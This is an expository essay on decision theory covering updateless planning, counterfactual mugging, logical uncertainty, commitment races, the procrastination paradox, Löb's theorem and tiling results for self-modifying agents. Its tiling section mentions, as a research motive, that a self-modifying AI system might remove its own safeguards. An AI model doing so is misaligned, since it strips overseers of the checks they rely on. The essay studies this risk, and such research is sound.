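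Demski thinks a decision-point alone doesn't count as a decision problem, because some agents could never be in the position described. His example is the harmless-smoking case that Spohn also used, but with a lesion instead of a gene explaining why smokers get cancer more often. A follower of CDT who likes smoking will smoke whether or not she has the lesion, so among people like her, smoking is not evidence of cancer. If she knows how she decides, she can't also believe that the general statistics apply to her.

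He therefore defines a decision problem as a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a course of events and its utility, perhaps with some randomness. The function may call the procedure at several decision-points, but can't inspect how it works. Counterfactual mugging fits this definition. The function tosses a coin and checks whether the procedure would pay $10 after heads. If it would, the function subtracts $10 on heads and adds $100 on tails. The average result is $45 for procedures that pay and $0 for those that refuse.

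He also asks that the problem be calibrated, meaning that the agent's beliefs match what happens when that agent is in the problem. In one of his two versions of this condition, observation calibration, each consultation comes with an observation o, and the agent's probability for any event must equal its true probability given o, if o can occur. An agent who sees heads must therefore be certain of heads. The predictor may still consult the same procedure about heads when the coin has landed tails, because the definition allows false observations inside a hypothetical. Procedures that update on heads then refuse to pay, and their average payoff is zero.

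Subjective-state calibration, the stricter version, requires the agent's beliefs to allow for these hypothetical consultations too. An agent asked for $10 then can't be sure that the coin landed heads, since she may exist only in the predictor's reasoning about a toss that landed tails. A thirder would give each possibility probability 1/2, so even after she updates, paying is worth 1/2 × 100 − 1/2 × 10 = $45 to her. A halfer would give the hypothetical probability 1/3, because she splits the probability of tails between the hypothetical agent and the real one, and paying is then worth about $26.67. Both pay, as long as they care about the real agent's money. Cooper and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning for Newcomb's problem. Demski dislikes building a view about self-locating belief into the definition, and he thinks observation calibration covers more cases, though he is not sure.

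David Lewis rejected a requirement like calibration. He granted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge could never face a Newcomb problem, but thought that decision theory should also cover what a partly rational agent ought to do. Demski replies that this makes sense when advising an agent, but that someone designing an agent has no reason to build in the flaw. He admits that real agents are often badly mistaken about their circumstances and that Bayesian updating doesn't always correct them. He thinks a more realistic theory would replace calibration with guarantees about what the agent can learn.

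These definitions help show which complaints against a theory are fair, but they don't by themselves show that the agent should pay. Someone who refuses can accept them all and still deny that the average over both results of the toss is what matters once she has seen one of them. Demski needs a further argument, which he takes from the study of agents in nature. An agent's parts mostly serve common purposes, and so do its decisions. A shark's skin, for example, helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. If the agent would pay $45 before the toss to stop herself refusing after it, and both choices are correct, then she works against herself by following correct advice. Demski thinks that good advice to a single agent shouldn't have this effect.

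He considers making this precise with a test: a procedure passes only if any alternative that is better by the preferences at one decision-point is worse by the preferences at another. Refusing fails in the symmetric version, where paying gains $90 on either result. In the original case, whether refusing passes depends on what the agent cares about after heads. If she still cares about the average over both results, refusing is worse than paying at every decision-point, so it fails. If she then cares only about the money she can actually get, paying costs her $10, so refusing passes.

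Demski accepts this. His tentative, unfinished proposal lets an agent treat the result of the toss as part of her uncertainty about what matters. An agent who wants money only in the real world may then refuse to pay. If she treated every fact this way, she would always act on her latest information, and if she had no uncertainty about what matters, she would be a fully updateless planner. This proposal is more plausible than an unconditional requirement to pay, but it makes his argument for paying depend on her purpose staying the same after heads, which is part of what is in dispute.

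### Where the prior comes from

Demski also concedes that updateless planning requires the designer to put a prior into the procedure, whereas CDT and EDT do not. The updateless rule yields the best procedure for any one problem that satisfies observation calibration, but no single procedure is best for all such problems. This is because the problem supplies the agent's beliefs after the observation, not the prior they came from.

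Suppose that the coin may not be fair. If the prior probability of tails is t, the expected value of paying is 100t − 10(1 − t), which is positive when t is above 1/11. An agent who began with t = 1/2 should pay, and one who began with t = 1/20 should refuse. Once they have seen heads, both are certain of heads, and they may agree about everything that could still affect them. A follower of CDT or EDT can decide from those present beliefs alone, but an updateless planner has to know what her prior was.

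Demski thinks this is a minor drawback if the agent already comes with a prior, as in many theoretical models of artificial agents. It is a bigger drawback for an agent whose basic concepts change as it learns, and one has to decide what the prior should include, such as which mathematical truths to assume. He suggests making the prior part of the agent's present state, so that the agent could revise it.

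Another commenter on Nesov's post showed how much can depend on the choice by adding a second predictor, No-mega, who asks for nothing and pays $100 to anyone who would have refused the first. Before meeting either, the agent assigns probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to facing the original game. In expectation, planning to pay is worth $45(1 − p) and planning to refuse is worth $100p, so she should plan to pay only if p is below 9/29, or about 0.31. If she started with a higher p, she should refuse the first predictor even when she knows she is facing it and not No-mega.

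## Learning what the plan did not allow for

An updateless planner needs a prior that includes some mathematics. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses the 10,000th decimal digit of pi in place of a coin. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it is odd, the predictor pays her $100, provided she would have paid the $10 had it been even. The agent hears these rules before she works out the digit, which turns out to be even.

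### A digit in place of a coin

The agent knows how pi is defined, and the definition settles the digit, but she hasn't done the calculation. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Bloom and Demski explain in *Logical Uncertainty* that probability theory typically does not allow for it. The theory assumes that an agent knows all of logic, so anyone certain of the definition of pi would also be certain of every digit.

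If her prior treats even and odd as equally likely, a policy of paying is worth $45, as with the coin, and she pays. If her prior already includes the digit, paying is worth −$10 and she refuses. Nobody could have known the result of the coin toss before it happened, but there was never such a time for the digit, so the choice of prior depends on how much thinking we let her do first.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, written after a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts a "stupid" agent, which can't compute the digit and should agree to pay, with a "smart" one. It is hard to draw a line between the two. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, an online follow-up to Nesov's post, asked whether one should still pay if the predictor replaced the digit with the 10,000th positive integer, or with 0. It seems absurd to pay $10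 because 0 might have been odd, and nearly as absurd to pay over an early digit of pi, which many people know by heart.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes a harder version, which the post credits to Wei Dai. The agent will be able to calculate the digit once she receives the offer, but she must choose her decision algorithm earlier, while she still thinks the digit is equally likely to be odd or even. By her beliefs at that time, the best algorithm still pays if it is shown a proof that the digit is even.

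A commenter on the same post objects that this version is not well defined. If the digit is odd, an agent who checked it would see that it was odd, so there is no fact about what she would do after verifying that it was even.

The answer depends on how the predictor makes its prediction. Suppose it runs a copy of her, tells the copy that the digit is even and lets the copy do its own arithmetic. She can then plan to calculate the digit and agree to pay only if it is odd. If it is even, she keeps her $10. If it is odd, the copy realizes that it is in a simulation and agrees to pay, and the real agent gets $100. Using her calculation this way is worth $50 in advance, compared with $45 for always paying. But if the predictor also feeds the copy a false result, as it must for the problem to match the coin version, the copy can't tell that anything is wrong, and she has to choose between $45 from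 always paying and nothing from always refusing.

### The case for waiting

An agent who fixes her whole policy before doing the calculation keeps the $45, but she may be unable to use what she later works out. In *UDT1.01*, a series of online posts, Diffractor (2024) calls an observation plannable if the agent could write an instruction for it in advance, as the hiker could for each forecast. An unplanned observation is one that affects her choice even though her policy has no entry for it.

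Her own calculations produce many observations she did not plan for. For instance, to choose a policy about secrets, she has to estimate how much she gains by being someone who never reveals them, and she reacts to the estimate without having planned how. She could add every possible estimate to the policy as a further observation, but the policy would then be far larger, and she would need more estimates to choose it.

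This gives her a reason to leave some choices to her later self. Suppose she can do A or B. After an hour's thought she will value A at 10 and B at 0, or else A at 0 and B at 8, and she now considers these results equally likely. If she decides now, she will choose A, because its expected value is 5 and B's is 4. If she waits, she will choose A in the first case and get 10, or B in the second and get 8, so she expects 9.

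In general, let V(a) be the value that she will later give to act a, and let E stand for her present expectation. Whatever she learns, the act that then looks best will look at least as good as any act she could name today. Therefore

E[maxₐ V(a)] ≥ maxₐ E[V(a)].

Good's theorem about free evidence rests on the same inequality. But here she doesn't need to list the things she might learn. A policy with the right entry for each of them would also be worth 9, if she could think of the entries.

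The inequality supports waiting only if deciding on an act now is worth no more than the value she expects her later self to give it. Diffractor calls this the most dubious assumption in the argument. It fails if her later estimates will be bad, as the dinner guest's were. If she will get the two cases the wrong way round, waiting is worth 0. The assumption also fails in counterfactual mugging, where her later self will see only the cost of paying.

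The assumption also requires that deciding early has no value of its own. Suppose a rival can see any commitment she makes now but cannot predict what she will choose in an hour. If she commits to A, he withdraws, which is worth another 6 to her. Deciding now is then worth 11, while waiting is still worth 9. Waiting would be better again if the rival could foresee her later choice and withdrew whenever it was going to be A. She would then get 16 half the time and 8 the other half, for an average of 12.

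Diffractor applies the argument to logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve those probabilities over time. In the long run, such an algorithm will prefer to compute for longer before it decides, if the assumption about early decisions holds.

### Asking the right past self

UDT1.01, a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), is Diffractor's attempt to keep the benefits of both waiting and commitment. The agent uses her latest beliefs about what her act will bring about, as a recursive planner does, but relies on her earlier selves' beliefs about the act's other effects. The value of an act has four kinds of terms.

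| Term | What it covers | Whose beliefs the agent uses |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Effects on her future | Her present self's |
| "Retrocausal" | Effects on how likely she was to reach this situation | Those of the past self who thought that this choice affected her |
| "Acausal" | Effects on branches she did not enter | Those of the latest self who did not know which branch she would enter |
| Correction | The value of early commitment that a later self would overlook | Those of the past self who expected the oversight |

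The retrocausal and acausal terms serve the same purpose as λ and b, the two extra numbers in Kosoy's update. In counterfactual mugging, the agent who sees heads judges what $10 is worth to her using her present beliefs, and judges the $100 using her beliefs from just before the toss.

Diffractor's general rule is to defer to the most recent self who could still bind the agent, had an opinion about the result of doing so, and had not yet seen how things turned out. A self who already knew that the coin had landed heads would ignore the $100. A much earlier self would rather wait to decide until she was better informed. The agent's future self may know more than either, but the agent doesn't yet have access to that self's beliefs.

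She also shouldn't consult the self she would have been in another branch. That self can't bind her, and in mathematical cases there may be no fact about what it believes. For example, if the 10,000th digit of pi is even, there may be no answer to what she would have thought had it been odd.

These terms are weights in a sum, so new information can outweigh an old promise. In the mugging, suppose she sees heads and then discovers that she needs the $10 for a train. Missing it would cost her another $300, a possibility she had never considered. Before the toss, the tails branch added 1/2 × $100 = $50 to the value of paying. With the same weighting, paying now subtracts 1/2 × $310 = $155, so she keeps her money. Diffractor compares this to a promise strong enough to hold when a life is at stake but not when the whole world is.

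The method also gives the agent less to keep track of. Suppose she has A possible acts and O possible observations at each of n steps. A full account of how each choice affects every other situation takes about A × O²ⁿ numbers. Under UDT1.01, she records only how a later choice changes her expected utility and the probabilities at the time, not where the benefit comes from, which takes about A × Oⁿ numbers. With two acts, two observations and 20 steps, the total falls from about 2.2 trillion to about 2.1 million, though it still doubles with each further step. She could reduce it much more by grouping similar situations, but Diffractor has no principled way to choose the groups.

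Diffractor claims an optimality result for UDT1.01. At any plannable observation, whatever the agent currently does there, adding a small amount of UDT1.01 improves the agent's result at least as much as adding the same amount of any other algorithm. The proof depends on assumptions that Diffractor calls concerningly strong.

Even if we accept them, the result covers only small changes. For example, the forgetful agent gets 1 for going left twice and 2 for going right twice. If she always goes left, no small change helps her, although always going right would double her payoff. So the result doesn't show that UDT1.01 finds the best policy.

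There is also no proof that a real reasoner could use the method. Diffractor found that plugging a logical inductor directly into UDT1.01 doesn't work. The agent must also have reasonable beliefs about which of her choices affect which situations. These beliefs come from unplanned thinking, and versions of her that have thought different things may disagree about them and work against one another.

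### Priors that need revising

UDT1.01 is one of many compromises between using every new fact and using none. Such compromises are called partial updatelessness, and they can't all be ranked by how updateless they are. For example, one agent might ignore the result of a coin toss but use a digit of pi, while another does the opposite.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) gives a reason to want some compromise. In its example, the predictor comes back every week to ask for money, always because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, the predictor would have paid out every week. Judged by the prior, the hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first, so an updateless planner pays forever. Demski expects that many people who would pay once would feel foolish long before the hundredth payment.

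The planner's prior may also include strange possibilities that keep affecting her choices even after she has ruled them out. In Demski's example, which works like the one with No-mega, she might have been born in a world of lizards who reward anyone who would refuse to pay on Earth. If the reward is $10,000, a prior probability of 1% for that world is enough to make her refuse, even when she is certain that she is on Earth. She needs a broad prior to learn from experience, but a broad prior is likely to include many such possibilities.

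Demski considers a condition he calls Eventual Learning. At each time, the agent applies the updateless rule to the beliefs she held at an earlier time, and that earlier time keeps moving forward without limit. For example, with a delay of one year, she would pay the weekly predictor for a year and then stop. She would still pay a predictor who tossed a new coin each week, because the beliefs she used would always predate the latest toss.

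Demski considers the objection that her self before the toss would want to prevent her from stopping. He replies that this self may not deserve so much trust. Suppose designers know exactly what people value but are unsure which of two priors best represents human beliefs. They would want their AI system to find out which is right and then use it, rather than keep compromising between the two. Demski thinks people are in a similar position with their own priors, which they are still working out.

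This is a good argument against committing permanently to the first available prior. It doesn't establish how long the delay should be, and Demski doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose a more specific reason for revision, which is thinking of a possibility for the first time, as distinct from learning that something is true. When this happens, a closed-minded updateless agent keeps her plan, while an open-minded one asks what prior she should have had at the start, had she thought of the possibility then, and follows the policy that is best by that prior among those still open to her. According to a comment on Demski's essay, the original proposal also let an agent revise her prior after philosophical reflection on how to set one.

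Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. The agent gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. The other driver predicts her policy and chooses his best response to it. If she would always drive on, he swerves and she gets 0. If she would swerve on seeing him drive on, he drives on and she gets −1. So she commits herself to driving on.

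She then sees him driving on, and it occurs to her for the first time that he may be a "crazy" driver who never swerves. If she should have given this a prior probability of c, always driving on was worth −10c and being ready to swerve was worth −1. At c = 1/5, always driving on was worth −2, so an open-minded agent swerves, while a closed-minded one keeps going and crashes if he is crazy.

But a normal driver can exploit her. He foresees that driving on will make her think of crazy drivers, so he drives on, she swerves, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always have both the policy that is best by her revised prior and protection against such exploitation. They prefer the best policy, which seems right in their example because the −1 already includes her loss to the normal driver and is still better than −2.

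They do not say when an open-minded agent would want to make herself closed-minded. She might want to because other people can predict a fixed policy more easily, which makes it a more effective commitment. The early decision would then have a value of its own, and the argument for waiting would fail again.

### When everyone wants to commit first

So far only one driver has had a choice about when to commit. Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that the situation is much worse when both have one. Each wants to commit to driving on before the other does. Learning more about the other driver could help a driver avoid a crash, but if her choice depends on what she learns, the other can take advantage of that.

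Suppose each driver thinks that waiting will end in having to swerve, for a payoff of −1, and that there is only a 5% chance that the other has already committed. Committing now then seems to be worth −0.5, so both commit, and both get −10. Neither driver has to observe anything for this to happen. Thinking about what the other will do gives a driver information they might have preferred not to use, so each has a reason to commit before thinking carefully.

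Learning everything first and deciding afterwards which facts to use doesn't help. Either that decision depends on the facts, in which case they have already influenced the agent's choice, or she is following a policy she fixed in advance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because she responds to it as her past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but objects that her past self had to use a prior that may have been badly wrong to decide which facts should influence her. Agents with different priors will decide differently, and may then fail to coordinate. Yudkowsky's reply shows that information is harmless by the standard of the agent's own prior, but not that two such agents will avoid a crash.

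Another commenter suggested that agents should update on calculations but not on observations. Such agents would never have a reason to avoid thinking. They would refuse to pay in most versions of the mugging with a digit of pi, but the commenter considers this a small loss because such cases are rare.

Soto objects that philosophers, following W. V. Quine, doubt that there is a sharp line between truths of logic and truths about the world. The commenter answers that a designer can draw the line anyway, by treating whatever the agent senses as observation and whatever she works out internally as calculation. This line is clear enough, but it leads to odd results. An agent would pay if she read the digit of pi in a book but refuse if she worked it out herself. Soto also objects that a rival who doesn't follow the rule may still gain by committing before he thinks.

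Another reply is that an agent can make bullying unprofitable. Suppose the payoffs are the same for both drivers, and she offers to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each an expected payoff of −0.5. If he refuses and drives on, she also drives on with probability 0.06. He then expects −0.6, so he does better by accepting the coin toss. If he drives on anyway, she expects −1.54 instead of the −1 she would get by always swerving. Her threat therefore works only if he can foresee it and responds to it. Soto adds that the other driver may have a different idea of what is fair and be ready to punish her for hers.

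Soto claims that no rule for deciding what to learn is good for every prior, and the replies don't refute this. He doesn't claim that conflict is inevitable. He expects that most thinking is safe and that agents may learn which kinds are. His main concern is with very advanced AI systems, and he thinks it less than 50% likely that most of them would settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

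### Where updating should begin

Diffractor's rule comes closest to a principle for this, and it helps explain why the request about 0 seems absurd. The agent has probably never had a past self who doubted that 0 was even and could also make commitments about it, so she has nobody to defer to and should refuse. She does have such a past self for the 10,000th digit of pi, provided that she hears the predictor's rules before she calculates the digit.

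If she does the calculation before she hears of the predictor, the self who didn't know the digit had no opinion about the predictor. The same is true in Nesov's original story, where she first hears of the game after the coin has landed. The rule then gives her a reason to pay only if her past self already believed that it is generally good to be a person who pays, or if we count the opinion she would have had if asked. She has to reconstruct that hypothetical opinion from her present beliefs, so she can't use it as an independent check on them.

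Every principle discussed here needs some such judgement to fix the starting point. Macé and colleagues' principle requires a judgement about what prior the agent should have had, and Demski's requires one about how long to delay. But the argument for waiting does support a default. An agent should use what she learns unless she can give a specific reason to keep to an earlier judgement, such as a rival who responds to commitments, a later self who will judge badly, or another branch that she still has reason to care about. Careful agents may still disagree about when they have such a reason, because each has to decide using the beliefs she already holds.

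## The button that is never pressed: trusting one's later self

An agent who leaves a choice to her later self has to trust that self to make it. Her trust can be misplaced even if her later self has sound judgement and the same aims. Suppose an agent will live forever and can press a button once, on any day. She gets 10 if she ever presses it, however long she waits, and 0 if she never does. Other things being equal, she would rather press it another day.

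On Monday she asks whether she can safely leave the button alone. She knows that on Tuesday she will either press it or be sure she will press it later. She trusts her own judgement, so she concludes that she will press it eventually in either case, and she leaves it. She reasons the same way every day and never presses the button, a result called the procrastination paradox.

### Why she never presses it

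Each day's conclusion is true if the next day's is true. But all the conclusions can be false together, and nothing in her reasoning rules this out. She mistakenly assumes that if her later self is sure the button will be pressed later, it will be. Her later self is sure only because she trusts a still later self, and so on without end.

The usual calculation doesn't reveal the mistake. Let V be the value of waking up with the button still unpressed. She can press it and get 10, or wait and wake up the next day in the same position, which is worth V. So V = max(10, V). This equation holds if V = 10, and waiting then looks as good as pressing. The same is true every day, so she may never press the button, although always waiting is worth 0.

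A deadline solves the problem. If someone will remove the button on Friday night, then waiting is worth 0 on Friday, so she presses it. On Thursday she can correctly predict this. She may still put it off until Friday, but her confidence that she will press it depends on a day when she can't wait any longer.

A discount on delay also works. If each day of delay reduces the value of pressing by a tenth, the equation becomes V = max(10, 0.9V). V can't be more than 10, so waiting is worth at most 9, and she presses the button on Monday. A slight doubt about herself has the same effect. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that she will never press the button after putting it off, waiting is worth 9.9.

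An updateless planner who compares whole policies doesn't need a last day or a discount to avoid waiting forever. Pressing on any particular day is worth 10 and always waiting is worth 0, so she can choose any day and keep to it.

*Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, an article about programs whose instructions depend on what a machine knows, offers another solution to what it calls the procrastinator paradox. If you assume that you will never wash the dishes unless you wash them now, then washing them now becomes critical. This assumption is accurate for the agent with the button, since she reasons in the same way every day. A follower of EDT could reach it by taking her waiting today as a sign that she will always wait. But the assumption can also make an agent do too much. In one of the article's settings, a machine that has to transmit a message sends it again in every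 round.

### The surprise examination

Another paradox comes from reasoning backward through one's future beliefs. A teacher announces that there will be an exam one day next week, Monday to Friday, and that the students won't expect it the evening before. One student reasons that it can't be on Friday, because by Thursday evening she would know that Friday was the only day left. With Friday ruled out, it can't be on Thursday either, because by Wednesday evening she would know that Thursday was the only day left. She rules out the other days in the same way and concludes that there will be no exam. The teacher gives it on Wednesday, and she is surprised.

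The student assumes that she will keep believing what she believes now. To rule out Friday, she imagines a Thursday evening with no exam so far and assumes she would still trust the announcement. But four days without an exam are evidence against the announcement. Suppose she starts out 90% confident that there will be an exam, spread equally over the five days at 18% each. By Thursday evening her probability for a Friday exam would be 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.10), or about 64%. She would not be sure of a Friday exam, so she can't rule it out, and the backward argument fails at its first step. She foresees this loss of confidence and it comes from conditionalization, so it is consistent with Reflection.

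We can also calculate how confident the student can be in the announcement. Say an exam surprises her if she thought it less than 50% likely the evening before. If c is the probability of no exam, a Friday exam can be a surprise only if its probability is below c. Thursday's probability must be below that of Friday and no exam combined, so it is below 2c. Similarly, Wednesday's is below 4c, Tuesday's below 8c and Monday's below 16c. The probabilities add up to 1, so 32c must be more than 1. She can therefore be at most about 97% confident that a surprise exam is coming.

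Philosophers disagree on the diagnosis. Some compare the case to Moore's paradox, which concerns statements such as "it is raining, but I don't believe it". On Thursday evening, "there will be an exam tomorrow, but I don't expect it" could be true, but the student couldn't sensibly believe it. Others think the problem is self-reference. If a surprise exam is one whose date the students can't deduce from the announcement, then the announcement is partly about itself, like the sentence "nobody knows that this sentence is true", which also seems to lead to a contradiction.

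These diagnoses help explain why the student can't be certain of the announcement, but the calculation shows that she doesn't need to be certain to take it seriously. If she believes the backward argument, she won't revise for the exam.

### Löb's theorem

An agent might try to avoid misplaced trust by requiring proof. Suppose a machine acts only if it has proved the act safe in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The machine is deciding whether to build a successor that will follow the same rule with the same system. It can't check the successor's acts one by one, because the successor will face situations that the machine can't foresee. The machine can prove that the successor will do only what the system proves safe. But to conclude that the successor will be safe, the machine must also prove that whatever the system proves safe really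 is safe.

Löb's theorem prevents this, because any system that can prove "if p is provable, then p is true" can also prove p. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If a system could prove even that the hypothesis is true if provable, it could prove the hypothesis itself. If the hypothesis were false, the system would then have proved a falsehood.

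One proof of Löb's theorem uses Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose the system proves "if p is provable, then p is true". If we add "p is false" as an axiom, the enlarged system can prove that p is not provable in the original system. This amounts to proving that the new axiom doesn't contradict the old ones, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must then be inconsistent. The old axioms therefore contradict "p is false", so they prove p.

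If the machine could prove the statement it needs about every possible act, it could prove that every act is safe, including the dangerous ones. It might be able to approve a successor that uses a weaker system. But that successor's own successor would need a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the last.

### Asking for less than truth

*Working through a small tiling result*, an online post, avoids the obstacle by changing what the machine has to prove. In its example, a robot counts as good if it takes a piece of chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good. The robot accepts a successor only after it finds a proof that the successor is good. It can approve a copy of itself because it can check that the copy takes the chocolate and knows that the copy accepts only successors with such a proof. It never has to infer that a statement is true because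 it is provable. However, concluding that the later robots will in fact take the chocolate still requires trusting the proofs.

This method doesn't work for the button, although it works for the chocolate, where each robot has to take a piece itself. Suppose we count a robot as good if it presses the button or hands over to a provably good successor. Consider a robot that hands over to a copy of itself if it can prove that the copy is good, and otherwise presses the button. It is good in either case, and this is easy to prove, so it finds the proof and hands over. Each copy does the same, and none of them presses the button.

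*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) also uses a condition weaker than truth. It adds a new predicate to a formal system and shows that the enlarged system can prove that the predicate applies to everything the system proves. An agent that requires only that the predicate apply to its successor's conclusions can then approve the successor. But some consistent systems, once enlarged, prove that the predicate applies to "0 = 1", so the designer has to assume more about the original system than its consistency.

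### Using probabilities

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from this observation. To trust its successor, a probabilistic agent only has to expect the successor's choices to turn out at least as well, on average, as any it could fix now. It can expect this without proving that all the successor's conclusions are true or committing to any particular one. Armstrong's observation removed an obstacle to such trust, but he didn't show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors.

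Reflection still has limits when an agent reasons about its own probabilities. One example is the sentence "next year I will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the agent's later probability is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false. Conditional on that, the agent should now think the sentence almost certainly false, but Reflection requires a probability of 0.5.

*Logical Induction* (2016), in which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical inductors, deals with this by making the supposition slightly inexact. A logical inductor now gives the sentence a probability of roughly 0.5, supposing that its later probability will be extremely close to 0.5. It can therefore trust its later beliefs in general and still expect to do better than its later self on the exact version of this question. Trust in later choices is harder to establish than trust in later beliefs, because the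 agent may also have to coordinate its choices across time.

### The two-button game

Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a game. An agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases the agent's memory of this, tells it that this is the second time, and has it choose again. The agent knows the payoffs throughout.

| | Other press is green | Other press is red |
|---|---|---|
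| This press is green | $10 | $0 |
| This press is red | $0 | $5 |

Wei Dai's original proposal, now known as UDT 1.0, uses the prior to choose one response at a time. If the agent thinks its other press has probability g of being green, green is worth 10g and red is worth 5(1 − g), so red is better when g is below 1/3. An agent that starts with g below 1/3 for both presses will choose red twice and get $5.

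Dai corrected this in 2010 with UDT 1.1, which compares whole policies. Pressing green both times earns $10, pressing red both times earns $5, and the two mixed policies earn nothing, so the agent presses green twice regardless of what it would otherwise have expected itself to do. UDT 1.0 also gets $10 if the experimenter doesn't tell the agent which press it is, because the agent then observes the same thing both times and has only one response to choose.

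*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* treats an agent's successive moments as players in a game and gives an example of a self-punishing but stable pattern. The two red presses are stable in the same way, because changing only one of them would reduce the payoff from $5 to nothing. The post offers a conjectural remedy, in which the moments adopt a common identity that gives them reason to trust one another. The agent who never presses her button also considers one response at a time, but she has the opposite problem of trusting her other selves too much.

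An agent that uses UDT 1.0 may want to change itself. Suppose it thinks its other press is only 20% likely to be green, so pressing red is worth $4 and pressing green is worth $2. At the first press, it gets the chance to press green and rewire itself to press green the second time too. This is worth $10, so it would pay up to $6 for the chance. An agent that uses UDT 1.1 would pay nothing, because it was already going to press green both times.

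### When an agent has no wish to change itself

A decision theory tiles if an agent that uses it does not want its later self to use a different one. The word comes from the way tiles repeat across a floor. Demski and colleagues are interested in tiling mainly because an AI system that can modify itself might remove its own safeguards. They also see it as a test of rationality, since a decision theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent.

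It was not obvious that updateless planning would pass this test. When *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* appeared in 2024, tiling was only a conjecture, and one commenter thought it was probably false. They pointed out that an agent designing its successor faces a different decision from the one the successor will face. Other agents' behavior may correlate with the designer's decision but not with the successor's, so the designer might prefer a successor that decides differently from itself.

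Demski and colleagues prove several theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches. In their model, some acts modify the agent by fixing how it will respond to particular observations. Each of these acts has an ordinary counterpart that looks the same from outside. For instance, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to. Every policy that includes self-modification therefore has an "effective policy", which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.

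The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, Policy Fairness, under which two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. As in the debate about functional decision theory, fairness means that outcomes depend on what an agent does and not on how it works inside. Any self-modifying policy has an effective policy that is just as good and involves no self-modification, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

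Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because a single calculation determines everything and no self has to trust another. They want a theorem that satisfies what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle in 2013. This principle says that a theorem about trust must allow for an agent that can't predict exactly what its later self will do, and so has to base its trust on more general facts about how its later self decides. A powerful agent will usually be in this position, because it can't work out every response in advance.

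### Theorems for one response at a time

UDT 1.0 looks more promising, because it chooses each response while it is uncertain about the others. But it needs an assumption, Policy Coordination, that rules out cases like the two-button game. The assumption is that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each act in it, taken singly, also looks at least as good as the agent's own act. An agent that expects to press red in the game violates this, because pressing green twice is the better policy but each green press looks worse.

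If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying act. Suppose it did strictly prefer one after some observation. Its policy would then include that act. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of the policy, which replaces the self-modifying act with an ordinary one, is just as good. By Policy Coordination, the ordinary act must then look at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference. Demski and colleagues criticize their own result for relying on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

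The next theorem, which is the most informative, replaces these assumptions with five others, in which the agent reasons about how it makes decisions. "Argmax" means the option with the highest value, and a "pair" is one act now with one later response.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-modifying act fixes exactly one response, to a different observation, and that response is an ordinary act. |
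| Fine-Grained Fairness | Fixing a response is worth the same as pretending to fix it and being going to respond that way anyway. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | Supposing that its later response will be whichever one belongs to the best pair, the agent expects at least the value of the best pair it could name. |
| Action Coordination | The agent is sure that the later response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair. |
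| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is sure that its later response will be whichever one looks best by itself. |

The proof compares a self-modifying act with the best ordinary act in five steps:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the self-modifying act is worth the same as a pair that consists of pretending to modify oneself now and giving the fixed response later.
2. This pair is worth no more than the best pair.
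3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary act now, supposing that the later response will be whichever one belongs to the best pair.
4. By Action Coordination, the agent can instead suppose that the later response will be whichever one looks best by itself, and the value stays the same.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already believes this, so the value is simply that of the best ordinary act.

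The agent therefore has no reason to fix its later response in advance, and it can conclude this without knowing what that response will be. An appendix gives an earlier version of the theorem with a stricter coordination assumption, that learning one response never changes which other response is best. The two-button game always violates this assumption, since the best reply to each color is the same color. Action Coordination is an improvement because an agent in the game satisfies it by thinking its other press is more than 1/3 likely to be green.

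### How much the theorems establish

Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption. Suppose a chess program has worked out that a certain queen move next turn would be worth 9. It knows it will play whichever move its search rates highest, but it hasn't run the search yet and values the move it will choose at 7. So it would rather commit to the queen move now. The assumption requires it to value the unknown move at 9 or more. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean Principle.

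Limited Self-Modification is also a severe assumption. They expect that other researchers can relax it, but not completely, because an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is. Fine-Grained Fairness excludes the case that worried the commenter, in which another agent's behaviour correlates with the decision to rewire oneself but not with the later response. In that case, the two sides of the assumed equation can differ.

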